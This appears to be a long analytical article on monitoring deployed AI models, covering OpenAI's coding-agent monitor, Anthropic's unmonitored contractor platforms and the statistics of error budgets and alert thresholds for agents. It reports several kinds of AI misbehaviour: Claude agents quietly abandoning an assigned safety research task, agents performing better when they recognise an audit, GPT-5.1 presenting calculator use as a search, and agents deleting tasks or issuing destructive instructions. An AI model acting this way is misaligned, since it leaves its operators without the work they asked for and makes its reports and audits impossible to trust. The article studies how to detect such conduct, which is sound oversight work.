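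OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical prediction for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger. For GPT-5.4, simulation predicted that 10.6 replies per 100,000 would encourage emotional reliance, slightly below the previous model's real rate, but the actual rate was three times the prediction. Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI tracked, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming nothing would change, though they did better for the kinds that changed most.

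The error on emotional reliance may arise because the new model writes only one reply. The earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model, so a simulation can't show how a user would respond to weeks of a warmer or more possessive tone. Williams and colleagues are less worried about this. In preliminary experiments, they found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and they expect to fix those differences.

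It is unclear whether this method would have caught the flattery of April 2025. It would have given OpenAI thousands of ordinary replies to compare with the old model's, a comparison the company lacked. But flattery is not one of the 20 tracked behaviours, although emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions overlap with it, so the audit would have had to detect it without being set up to look for it. In a retrospective check, the audit found the only new misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in the period it studied. GPT-5.1 had used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This one success is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

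### Conversations that turn sour

Another approach uses people's reactions to find failures that nobody has defined in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to judge past ChatGPT conversations. The models looked for conversations where the user's mood worsened, then assessed whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. They quoted evidence for each problem and rated its severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe). Further AI analysis then grouped the problems by theme.

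In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The failure became obvious only when the user came back, annoyed, and said all the data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help instead of giving that help, although any one of those endings would have been fine on its own.

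Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. This makes them worth reviewing, but most could still contain no violations. Suppose that the user's mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 4% of these contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. Reviewers who read only those 10,000 would find 400 conversations with violations and 9,600 without. They would miss 1,800 conversations with violations among the other 90,000.

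A user's mood can worsen even when the model has done nothing wrong. They may be describing a divorce, or angry that ChatGPT rightly refused to help them hurt someone. Length could also explain part of the doubled rate, because a longer conversation has more opportunities both for a violation and for the user to become tired or annoyed. A judge that has read an angry complaint may also be more likely to find fault with the reply before it. Sheahan does not report comparing conversations of similar length or hiding the user's reaction from the judges, both of which would be useful checks.

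OpenAI tested the judges on a mix of real conversations and ones that human testers had designed to provoke bad behaviour. Human experts had rated how severe the problems were. GPT-5, the most capable judge, matched these ratings more closely than two older models, o3 and o1. It also had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, mainly because it found more of the real problems. But OpenAI had deliberately made bad behaviour more common in the test than in ordinary use, where the judge's precision would be lower.

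Worsening mood among users would have been a poor warning sign of the problems with the GPT-4o update, since someone who is told that their terrible business plan is brilliant will probably leave happy, as will someone whose delusion the model confirms. A developer that monitors users' mood should therefore investigate unexplained improvements as well as declines, and separately measure how often the model endorses a bad plan or a false belief.

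### Comparing versions, languages and groups of users

Williams and colleagues found that failure rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than they changed with the next release. Exams, holidays, news and changes to the system prompt can all affect these rates, so a developer who compares a new version's figures with the previous version's may mistake these effects for effects of the release. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions during the same weeks avoids much of this problem.

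Rare failures also require very large samples. OpenAI would have to grade about 620,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in emotional-reliance failures from 12.6 to 18.9 per 100,000 replies, at the usual 5% significance level. If users' mood normally worsens in 10% of conversations, OpenAI could detect a rise to 10.5% with about 58,000 conversations from each version. Mood is a much less direct measure of harm, but tracking it could reveal a change in a language with fewer users, where the developer will never have enough serious failures to count.

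OpenAI already has much of the information it would need for such comparisons. It has published usage figures by main language for languages with at least 1 million active users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds breakdowns by age, inferred gender and geography.

A higher rate of sour conversations in Finnish than in Spanish could reflect differences in how people express irritation or in how well the judge understands each language, so it would not prove that ChatGPT treats Finns worse. Comparing each language with its own past would be more informative. If the rate in Finnish rose with a new version while the rates elsewhere stayed level, native speakers could review a sample. Developers should also expect false alarms, because comparing 20 behaviours in 30 languages means 600 tests, of which about 30 would look significant by chance at the 5% level.

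Figures for vulnerable groups matter more than another overall average. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* describes OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, which says that fewer than 2% of them use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. Knowing how often the model fails that small group would be far more useful than knowing the average teenager's screen time.

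The charity Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen test accounts and found that alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI objected that the safeguards may not have been fully active during most of the testing. The sample was too small to establish a failure rate, but the results justify asking OpenAI for one.

### The privacy objection

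These analyses use software to read conversations that people may have considered very private. OpenAI limited them to users who let it use their data to improve its models. For deployment simulation, it also removed identifying details and published only totals. These protections are sensible, but a person who left the data-sharing setting on may not have expected an AI judge to assess their mood while they talked about their marriage. Removing a name also does little to protect someone whose conversation describes an unusual life.

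Protecting privacy also makes the figures less representative. Williams and colleagues excluded users who refused permission, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, where people might discuss what they most want to hide. They also covered only the GPT-5 series' Thinking models. The failure rate among people in distress could therefore be higher or lower than the published figures.

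A developer can estimate how often its model encourages dependence from a random sample of conversations, without knowing who anyone is. It should do so, provided it tells users plainly and lets them refuse. Helping a particular user requires knowing much more about them. Since May 2026 OpenAI has described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. They may save lives, because a request that looks innocent on its own can look very different given what the user wrote earlier. But they are also records of an identifiable person's mental state, so they need stricter limits than aggregate statistics do.

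Privacy also makes it hard for outsiders to check the results. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. Their estimates were typically within a factor of about three of the real failure rates. However, the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and people who know that strangers will read their messages may avoid sensitive subjects. Even a sample of 100,000 replies would contain only about four self-harm failures at GPT-5.4's rate.

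As a compromise, Transluce made its simulated users more realistic using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people seek mental health support from their chatbots. An auditor could go further by grading a random sample of real conversations inside the company's own systems and leaving with only the totals.

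## How OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their models in use

Unlike a chatbot, whose bad replies do harm through the people who read them, an agent with access to files and passwords can do damage directly. Developers therefore monitor agents mainly to catch individual harmful actions, and secondarily to estimate how often they occur. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring. Fast classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs as it works, slower ones examine whatever the fast ones flag, and offline monitors periodically review stored logs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published mostly reassuring results from such monitoring. But both have left important activity unmonitored, and neither has shown convincingly how many violations its monitors miss.

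### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring the agents its staff used to write code. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. It read each agent's whole trajectory, which is the record of everything the agent saw, wrote as reasoning and did with its tools during one run. The monitor needed this context because the same command to delete a folder could be what the user asked for or a serious mistake.

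The monitor grades suspected violations by severity, and OpenAI sends the more severe ones to human reviewers within 30 minutes. An agent can do a lot in half an hour, so this design is better suited to problems that build up over hours than to a single destructive command.

The severity of an alert can be hard to grade. In one of OpenAI's examples, an automated program asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually began replying with its own instructions, including one to delete a folder of access keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. The case is minor if severity depends on what the agent seemed to intend, but serious if it depends on what would have happened had another program obeyed. Without a written rule for such cases, the number of severe alerts could change when OpenAI switches to a new monitor,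 even if the agents behave as before.

The monitor is also closely related to the agents it reviews and may share their blind spots. OpenAI runs several different monitors on each trajectory, including older models. Two monitors that each catch 80% of violations together catch 96% if their misses are independent, but only 80% if they miss the same ones. An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor, so monitors should judge the agent's actions separately from its reasoning as well.

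### Five months of results

By March the monitor covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and over five months it had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many from tests in which staff provoked misbehaviour. None triggered a highest-level alert. OpenAI said it had not detected any real cases of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

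If there were at least 10 million trajectories, 1,000 alerts is at most 1 in 10,000. The rate of moderate alerts in ordinary work was lower, since there were probably more trajectories and many of the alerts came from tests. The violation rate could be higher than the alert rate. If 500 of the alerts were real violations in ordinary work and the monitor caught a quarter of all such violations, there were 2,000 in total, or 1 in 5,000 trajectories using the 10 million minimum.

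A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully. OpenAI's reviewers are in a much better position than nurses who hear an alarm every eight minutes, at least for alerts at this level. OpenAI could probably handle a lower alert threshold. Reviewing ten times as many alerts, at 15 minutes each, would take about 17 hours of work a day. More of them would be false, but reviewers would learn what falls just below the current threshold.

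The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of top-level events, but the bound depends heavily on what one assumes about the monitor and the trajectories:

| Assumptions about 10 million trajectories | Upper bound on the rate of top-level events |
|---|---|
| The monitor catches every event, and all trajectories are independent | 1 in 3.3 million |
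| Recall is 50% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Recall is 10% | 1 in 330,000 |
| Recall is 50%, and trajectories come in groups of 1,000 that behave alike and that the monitor judges alike | 1 in 1,700 |

The last row is deliberately pessimistic, but some grouping is likely because staff often give the same model similar tasks. An upper bound for several models together may also be too low for the newest one. If the newest model produced only 1 million of the trajectories, a clean record puts the upper bound on its rate at 1 in 330,000, even with perfect recall.

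The monitor did not cover 0.1% of trajectories, or about 10,000 in every 10 million. These came mainly from bespoke or local setups, so they are not a random sample of OpenAI's work. If 1 in 100 of them contained a violation, the monitor missed 100 violations, a substantial number compared with 1,000 moderate alerts.

The March figure of 99.9% applied only to internal coding. It left out the unmonitored July tests behind the Hugging Face breach, which were a much larger gap. The figure could therefore be accurate without measuring coverage of the agents that most needed monitoring. OpenAI would have learned more from a separate coverage figure for each kind of internal use, starting with agents that were practising attacks.

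After the breach, OpenAI improved the monitor and told staff to respond to a top-level alert by pausing the activity unless they could quickly show that the alert was false. This rule is stronger than sending a case to a reviewer within 30 minutes, because the agent stops if nobody can work out what happened. The March results are from an earlier version of the system, so they are a poor guide to how well the current one works.

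### Recall on the cases people noticed

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged everything its employees independently reported, along with problems they had not reported. This is encouraging, but the comparison measures the monitor's recall only on cases that people noticed.

In a hypothetical set of 100 violations, 20 are obvious to the person using the agent, such as a deleted file, and 80 are not, such as an unnecessary look at a colleague's folder. A monitor that catches all 20 obvious violations and half of the others has a recall of 60%. If employees report only the obvious violations, the monitor's recall would appear to be 100% when judged against their reports.

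The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported 5 cases and the monitor caught them all, its recall on cases of that kind could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. The lower limit would be 86% with 20 reports and 97% with 100. These limits assume that OpenAI did not adjust the monitor after seeing the same reports.

In the study of ChatGPT conversations that went badly, OpenAI found that AI judges identified some problems that users apparently couldn't notice. People are unlikely to report such problems, so employees' reports can't be used to test whether a monitor catches them.

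People sometimes notice what automated measures miss. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the report Anthropic published that August, describes a group of Claude agents that shared a notebook while working on a safety research task. One agent had misgivings about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques and wrote this decision in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. They broke no safeguard, and the automated scores stayed normal because they measured only what the agents produced. The agents had written their reasons in the notebook, but three days passed before someone wondered why progress was slow and opened it.

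### The figure of 38.3%

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The study used Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024, which contained hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents.

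Most of these incidents had little to do with a model breaking rules. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and 14.5% involved invalid output, such as low-quality answers or a content filter that blocked the wrong things. Users often reported invalid output themselves, which makes sense because a service that returns fluent but meaningless text may produce no error for a monitor to count.

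The monitors were also immature. Nearly half of Microsoft's AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. The AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with about 74 for other services. The false-alarm rate was 11.0% for the AI services and 3.8% for the others.

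The 38.3% figure doesn't measure the share of incidents the monitors missed. It may include incidents that customers complained about shortly before a monitor would have raised an alert, and it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, because they don't appear in the records. False alarms hardly affect the figure, since removing them from both groups raises the human share only to about 39%.

The finding also can't be applied directly to OpenAI's monitor. One of Microsoft's monitors raised an alert when more than 4% of calls failed in an hour, whereas GPT-5.4 Thinking can read what an agent did and judge whether it made sense. It should be much better at recognising bad behaviour that produces no error. But even at Microsoft, which has extensive automated monitoring, people reported a large share of incidents. That is a good reason to keep an easy way for staff and customers to report problems,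 however good the monitor seems.

### Measuring what a monitor misses

The most direct way to measure recall is to plant violations and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 180 out of 200, its recall on such cases is 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Planting the violations among real trajectories without telling the reviewers also tests whether they respond correctly to the alerts.

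OpenAI may already have much of the data it needs to estimate recall. Many of its 1,000 moderate alerts came from deliberate tests, so it could compare these with the tests that should have triggered an alert but didn't. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of, but it would still be more informative than the comparison with employees' reports, which includes only what staff noticed.

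Reading trajectories that the monitor did not flag can reveal unexpected kinds of violation, but reviewing a simple random sample can take a lot of time. Suppose a monitor has caught 500 violations among 10 million trajectories. To show that it missed fewer than 500 others, reviewers would have to show that the violation rate among the unflagged trajectories is below 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, they would have to read 60,000 of them without finding a violation, which would take 10,000 hours at ten minutes each.

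Reviewers can save most of this effort by concentrating on trajectories that came close to triggering an alert. If they read a random 1,000 of the 100,000 trajectories with the highest suspicion scores below the threshold and find 5 violations, the group contains an estimated 500 missed violations. That is as many as the monitor caught, so recall is probably no better than about 50%. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 5 violations, and its 95% interval runs from about 160 to nearly 1,200. The millions of lower-scoring trajectories could contain more violations, particularly of a kind the monitor doesn't recognise at all, so reviewers should also read a few hundred of those at random.

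### Alerts for developers

OpenAI also monitors agents that customers run on its Astra models. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the system checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, such as when it accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. A flag means someone should review the agent's actions, not that the agent or the user broke a rule.

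What the system can do depends on how a developer's software connects to the model. OpenAI offers two main interfaces, the Responses API and the older Chat Completions API. To stop a conversation, the system must recognise the next request as part of the same conversation. It can do this if the software uses persisted reasoning (which carries the model's reasoning between requests), a WebSocket (a connection that stays open) or OpenAI's compaction (which shortens a long conversation so it can continue).

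| How the software sends requests | Monitored? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, a WebSocket or compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes, with alerts if the developer has set them up | No |
| Chat Completions API | Not by this system, though other safety checks apply | No |

A company that sends 70% of its requests in the first way, 20% in the second and 10% in the third has 90% coverage for detection but only 70% for automatic stopping. It should track both figures, because a manager who hears "90% monitored" may assume OpenAI would interrupt a dangerous agent in all of those cases. Developers should also check which requests are covered, because OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* mentions monitoring only for requests sent in the first way.

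Even an automatic stop may come too late, because the system reviews actions asynchronously and the agent continues without waiting for approval. If an agent deletes a customer database in two seconds and the monitor takes thirty to recognise the problem, the stop prevents only what the agent would have done next. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. Anthropic's risk documents list asynchronous monitoring separately from blocking measures such as sandboxes.

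Developers can have OpenAI send alerts to a server they run. Each alert contains only an identification number, which the developer's software uses to look up the category of concern and the request involved. The record may not include a reason, for example if the customer has chosen not to let OpenAI retain its data. If the record shows that OpenAI paused a request, the developer still has to check whether the agent stopped, because the entry shows only that the system registered a block. OpenAI warns that alerts are not a complete audit history, so a company that wants to calculate a violation rate needs its own logs.

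False alarms disrupt work more in some products than in others. When the system pauses a chat, the user can usually read the findings, compare them with the agent's actions and resume the chat if nothing is wrong. OpenAI keeps monitoring the chat afterwards and can pause it again. But users cannot resume chats that OpenAI ends, for example on mobile devices or when it retains no data, or conversations stopped through the API. A false alarm ten hours into an API task could therefore waste most of that work. Letting users resume wastes less work, but if most pauses prove unnecessary, users may start resuming chats without reading the findings.

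### Anthropic's unmonitored platforms

Anthropic discovered in 2026 that a major safeguard, its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons, had never run on its human feedback platforms. Contractors use these platforms to talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers, partly to produce training data. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. It affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, according to Anthropic's August risk report, cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted these people, but in many cases not strictly enough to keep out someone planning an attack.

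The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious exchanges reached reviewers. The number of alerts from these platforms was therefore zero, as it would have been if every contractor had behaved perfectly.

An overall coverage figure could have hidden this gap. If Anthropic's classifiers had covered 10 billion exchanges elsewhere, total coverage would have been 98.7%, even though coverage on the feedback platforms was 0%. Calculating coverage for each platform would have exposed the problem, but only if the feedback platforms were on the list. They might not have been, because Anthropic had not considered them as a source of risk in its February risk report. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

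Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could check afterwards for misuse. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed every message people had sent during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers sought harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the testers' transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations with potentially dual-use content, which could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

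This makes serious misuse on the platforms less likely, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. But reading flagged transcripts shows only how many of the flags were correct, not how much Sonnet 5 missed. Staff could have estimated that by checking whether it flagged the testers' known attempts and by reading a sample of the transcripts it had passed. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

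The review also suggests that Anthropic could have noticed sooner from the absence of flags. Its own teams and testers produced 1,135 of the high-risk transcripts, an average of more than three a day, and working classifiers would probably have flagged many of them. Testing tends to come in bursts, so a day without flags would have meant little. But a month without any, on a platform where people were deliberately asking for dangerous information, should have prompted someone to check that the classifiers were on.

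To detect such failures without relying on luck, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends that logging continue when someone turns off blocking, and that engineers regularly send known violations through each safeguard to see whether it responds. An independent system can also record every request and compare the total with the number the monitor processed. If the platform handled 400,000 exchanges in a day and the classifiers processed none, the mismatch would show up that evening, even if nobody had tried to misuse the model.

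Anthropic learned of another incident from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The access route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but reporting only that response time would leave out the weeks when the route was open.

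Gaps in monitoring also make incidents harder to explain. One of Anthropic's internal agents, working outside the company's offline monitoring, deleted a large number of tasks, and staff could not establish why because too few logs survived. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

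Anthropic's wider case that its models pose little catastrophic risk relies heavily on coverage. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) summarises one of the company's arguments: a model would have to think about a harmful plan many times before it succeeded once, so monitors would catch it at least once. Even a monitor with a recall of only 30% would have about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of missing all ten of ten independent attempts.

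But the misses may not be independent. If a monitor doesn't recognise a certain kind of plan, or doesn't cover the place where the agent is working, it will miss every attempt. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice in time, because its models had already attacked real websites during tests without the company realising. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, makes a similar criticism in a letter, noting that Anthropic began the search that found those attacks two days after OpenAI disclosed its own. The criticism is fair for tests that nobody was monitoring, but weaker for work that Anthropic's monitors cover. For that work, the company could answer it by publishing the share of planted violations its monitors catch.

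## A worked example: budgets and alert thresholds for an AI agent

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that edits documents and sends emails for office workers, in 2 million sessions a month. The company wants to know how often the agent oversteps its task, when to call an engineer and how many reviewers to hire. The numbers in this example are hypothetical, and a real company would have to measure its own.

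The company tolerates minor scope violations, such as opening a stray folder, in 0.1% of sessions, which gives the agent a budget of 2,000 violating sessions a month. The company has also agreed that if the agent exceeds this budget, it will get no new tools or permissions until it has stayed within budget for a full month.

### From flags to violations

The company's monitor has a recall of *s* = 80% and wrongly flags *f* = 0.05% of compliant sessions. Last month it flagged 2,200 sessions, or *q* = 0.11% of the total. A manager who counted every flag as a violation would conclude that the agent was 200 sessions over budget.

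To correct this, let *p* be the true violation rate. The monitor flags a share *s* of the violating sessions and a share *f* of the compliant ones, so

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*) = (0.0011 − 0.0005) ÷ (0.8 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.00075

The true rate is about 0.075%, or 1,500 sessions, which is three quarters of the budget. The monitor caught about 1,200 of these, missed 300 and wrongly flagged another 1,000 sessions.

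Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI models that grade other models' answers. It is only as good as the estimates of *s* and *f*. The same 2,200 flags could mean very different things:

| Recall (*s*) | Compliant sessions wrongly flagged (*f*) | Estimated violating sessions | Share of budget |
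|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.02% | 2,250 | 113% |
| 80% | 0.05% | 1,500 | 75% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 750 | 38% |
| 60% | 0.05% | 2,000 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 6,000 | 301% |

The first and third rows differ by only 6 false flags per 10,000 compliant sessions, but the agent is over budget in one and far below it in the other. Small errors in *f* matter this much because nearly all sessions are compliant.

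A recall of 80% may also be optimistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked agents handling customer transactions and found a recall of about 20%. That figure is the share of defect patterns the judge recognised, not the share of individual bad replies, so it can't be used directly in the formula. In one case the judge reported no defects, and no correction can recover a violation rate from a count of zero.

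The formula can also give impossible answers. If the monitor flagged only 900 sessions next month, *q* would be smaller than *f* and the estimated violation rate would be negative. The likely explanation is that the company's estimate of *f* is out of date or the monitor has partly stopped working. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together, because the monitor then barely distinguishes violations from good behaviour.

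### Auditing the monitor

Having people label a random sample of sessions and counting how many compliant ones the monitor flagged gives an imprecise estimate of *f* when false flags are rare. Here, 10,000 compliant sessions would contain only about five false flags. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, a company with 10,000 labelled compliant sessions and 200 labelled violations could estimate only that the agent had between about 400 and 2,600 violating sessions, a range too wide to show whether the agent was within budget.

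Auditing the flags is much more efficient. Suppose reviewers read a random 400 of the 2,200 flags and find 218 real violations. Scaled up to all 2,200 flags, that means about 1,200 real violations and 1,000 false flags. Dividing the false flags by the 2 million compliant sessions gives *f* = 0.05%. If recall is known, the margin of error is only about 120 sessions either way. The company should repeat this audit every month, because *f* can change when new customers bring unusual but legitimate tasks.

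Reading random sessions is also a slow way to estimate recall, because only about 1 in 6,700 unflagged sessions contains a missed violation. The company therefore relies mainly on planted violations. If the monitor flags 160 of 200 planted violations, its recall on such cases is 80%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. Accounting for this uncertainty and that from the audit of flags, the company estimates 1,500 violating sessions, plus or minus about 160, which is comfortably within budget.

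Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased even if the labelled sessions are a different mix from the live ones, as with a test set containing 200 violations. But the monitor must be as good at catching real violations as planted ones. Planted violations may be easier to catch, so reviewers should still read some unflagged sessions, especially those that came close to triggering a flag.

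The company should draw its audit samples from real use, because an agent may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) calculates the possible effect on an audit of 400 tasks with a failure limit of 5%. An agent that normally fails 6% of the time, but fails 60% less often when it recognises an audit, would pass the audit 74% of the time if it recognised every task. If the auditor secretly picked 400 live tasks and judged them afterwards, the agent would pass only 0.2% of the time. deVadoss suggests that the auditor publish an encrypted commitment to the selection beforehand, so that nobody can swap difficult cases for easier ones.

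### Alerts for sudden failures

A monthly estimate arrives too late if an update causes a sudden rise in violations. The company therefore adopts Google's most urgent alert, which fires at a burn rate of 14.4, or 14.4 times the average rate of violations the budget allows. If traffic is even, the agent handles 2,778 sessions an hour, and its budget allows an average of 2.8 violations in that time. The alert should fire at 40 violations an hour.

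The company sees only the monitor's flags, so the alert threshold has to be a number of flags. With 40 violations in the hour, the monitor would catch 32 and add about one false flag, so the threshold is 33 flags. A normal hour has about three flags. If the company set the threshold at 40 flags instead, it would not get an alert until there were about 48 violations.

The same calculation converts the rest of Google's recommended thresholds:

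| Long window | Burn rate | Violations at the threshold | Flags at the threshold | Flags in a normal period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 40 | 33 | 3 |
| 6 hours | 6 | 100 | 88 | 18 |
| 24 hours | 3 | 200 | 193 | 73 |
| 3 days | 1 | 200 | 260 | 220 |

False flags hardly affect the one-hour alert but make up 100 of the 260 flags in the three-day alert. If *f* rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, the monitor would produce about 260 flags in three days even if the agent behaved as before. The slower alerts should therefore prompt a quick audit of recent flags before anyone attributes the alert to the agent.

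Real traffic is uneven. At 3 a.m. the agent might handle 300 sessions in an hour, and a burn rate of 14.4 would mean about four flags. One customer's faulty script could easily produce all four. The alert should show how many customers the flags come from, so the engineer can tell a local problem from a general one.

### Cumulative sums for slow drift

The agent could also get worse gradually. Suppose its violations rise from 1,500 to 1,800 a month. It is still within budget but will soon exceed it if the trend continues. The monitor flags about 81 sessions a day instead of 73. Daily counts normally vary by about 9 either way, so no single day looks unusual, and the total for any three days has about a 1 in 6 chance of reaching 260.

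A cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output, adds up small excesses that would be insignificant alone. Each day the company calculates

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of flags on day *t*, and *k* is a reference value between the normal count and the one the company wants to detect. The sum starts at zero, and the maximum stops it from going negative, so a month with few flags can't hide a later problem. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, *h*.

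With *k* = 77 and *h* = 50, five days might look like this:

| Day | Flags | Flags minus 77 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | +5 | 5 |
| 2 | 79 | +2 | 7 |
| 3 | 85 | +8 | 15 |
| 4 | 74 | −3 | 12 |
| 5 | 88 | +11 | 23 |

At the normal rate, the sum usually falls back towards zero, because an average day has four fewer flags than *k*. At the new rate, it rises by about four a day. By a standard approximation, the chart would detect the change in about 12 days on average and raise a false alarm roughly once every two and a half years. A lower limit would detect drift sooner but raise more false alarms.

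These figures hold only if daily counts vary by chance alone. If Mondays are always busy, the company should replace 77 with a value that depends on each day's traffic. The chart also can't show whether violations or false flags have increased. Eight extra flags a day could mean ten extra violations, or a rise in *f* from 0.05% to 0.062%, so the company should again audit recent flags after an alarm.

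### Why repeated checking raises false alarms

If the company ran an ordinary statistical test every morning and raised an alarm whenever the result was significant at the 5% level, each test would have a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing had changed. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. To bring the monthly chance down to 5%, the company would have to run each daily test at a level of about 0.17%, which would make small changes much harder to detect.

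A cumulative sum chart avoids this problem because the company chooses *h* to account for daily checking. But false alarms still add up across charts. A company that ran 20 charts, one for each rule, would get about eight false alarms a year.

Repeated checking can also make a bad agent look good. If the true violation rate is at the limit, an audit might find it under budget half the time by chance. A team that repeats a failed audit once would then have a 75% overall chance of passing. The company should fix the date and size of each audit in advance and count every result.

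Regulators would face the same problem if developers could resubmit an agent after losing approval. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 applications in which 30% of the versions were unacceptable, with a failure rate right at the legal limit. When the regulator used a 5% error level for every application, it wrongly approved at least one version in 23% of the sequences. Halving the error level after each application reduced this to 1%, but the test soon became so strict that the regulator approved only 21% of the acceptable versions.

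Another method, alpha-investing, restores some of the regulator's tolerance for error with each approval. Using it, the regulator approved 92% of the acceptable versions, and about 3% of all approvals were wrong, but 34% of the sequences included at least one wrong approval. That could be a reasonable trade-off for minor violations, though even one wrong approval may be too many for an agent whose failure could be a disaster.

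### How many reviewers it takes

The monthly workload for reading every flag, at *m* minutes each, is

hours = sessions × [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)] × *m* ÷ 60

At five minutes each, reading all 2,200 flags would take about 183 hours, which is more than one full-time reviewer can do. The company can estimate the violation rate without reading them all. Reading 400 flags takes 33 hours, checking the 160 planted violations that the monitor flags takes 13, and reading 1,000 unflagged sessions takes 83. The total is about 130 hours, or roughly one full-time job.

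This plan leaves about 1,800 flags unread, and nearly 1,000 of them are real violations. For each unread flag, the company could automatically show the user what the agent opened and ask whether the agent needed to open it. The answers would provide extra evidence for little effort, although people often dismiss such questions.

The formula also shows how much extra review a more sensitive monitor would require. If a lower threshold raised recall from 80% to 90% but also raised *f* from 0.05% to 0.2%, the monitor would flag about 5,350 sessions a month, and reading them all would take 446 hours. It would catch 150 more violations, with about 1 hour and 45 minutes of extra review for each. That much review would be hard to justify for a stray folder but well worth it for a break-in.

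### A separate budget for severe violations

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, counts scope violations, policy breaches, invented actions and cost overruns against a single error budget. A single budget is easy to manage, but it would let an agent offset a serious breach by overspending less often. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) instead proposes separate budgets for decision-critical, customer-facing, internal and experimental uses. This is better, but an office agent can open a stray folder and attack an outside system in the same session, so the company also needs separate budgets for different levels of severity.

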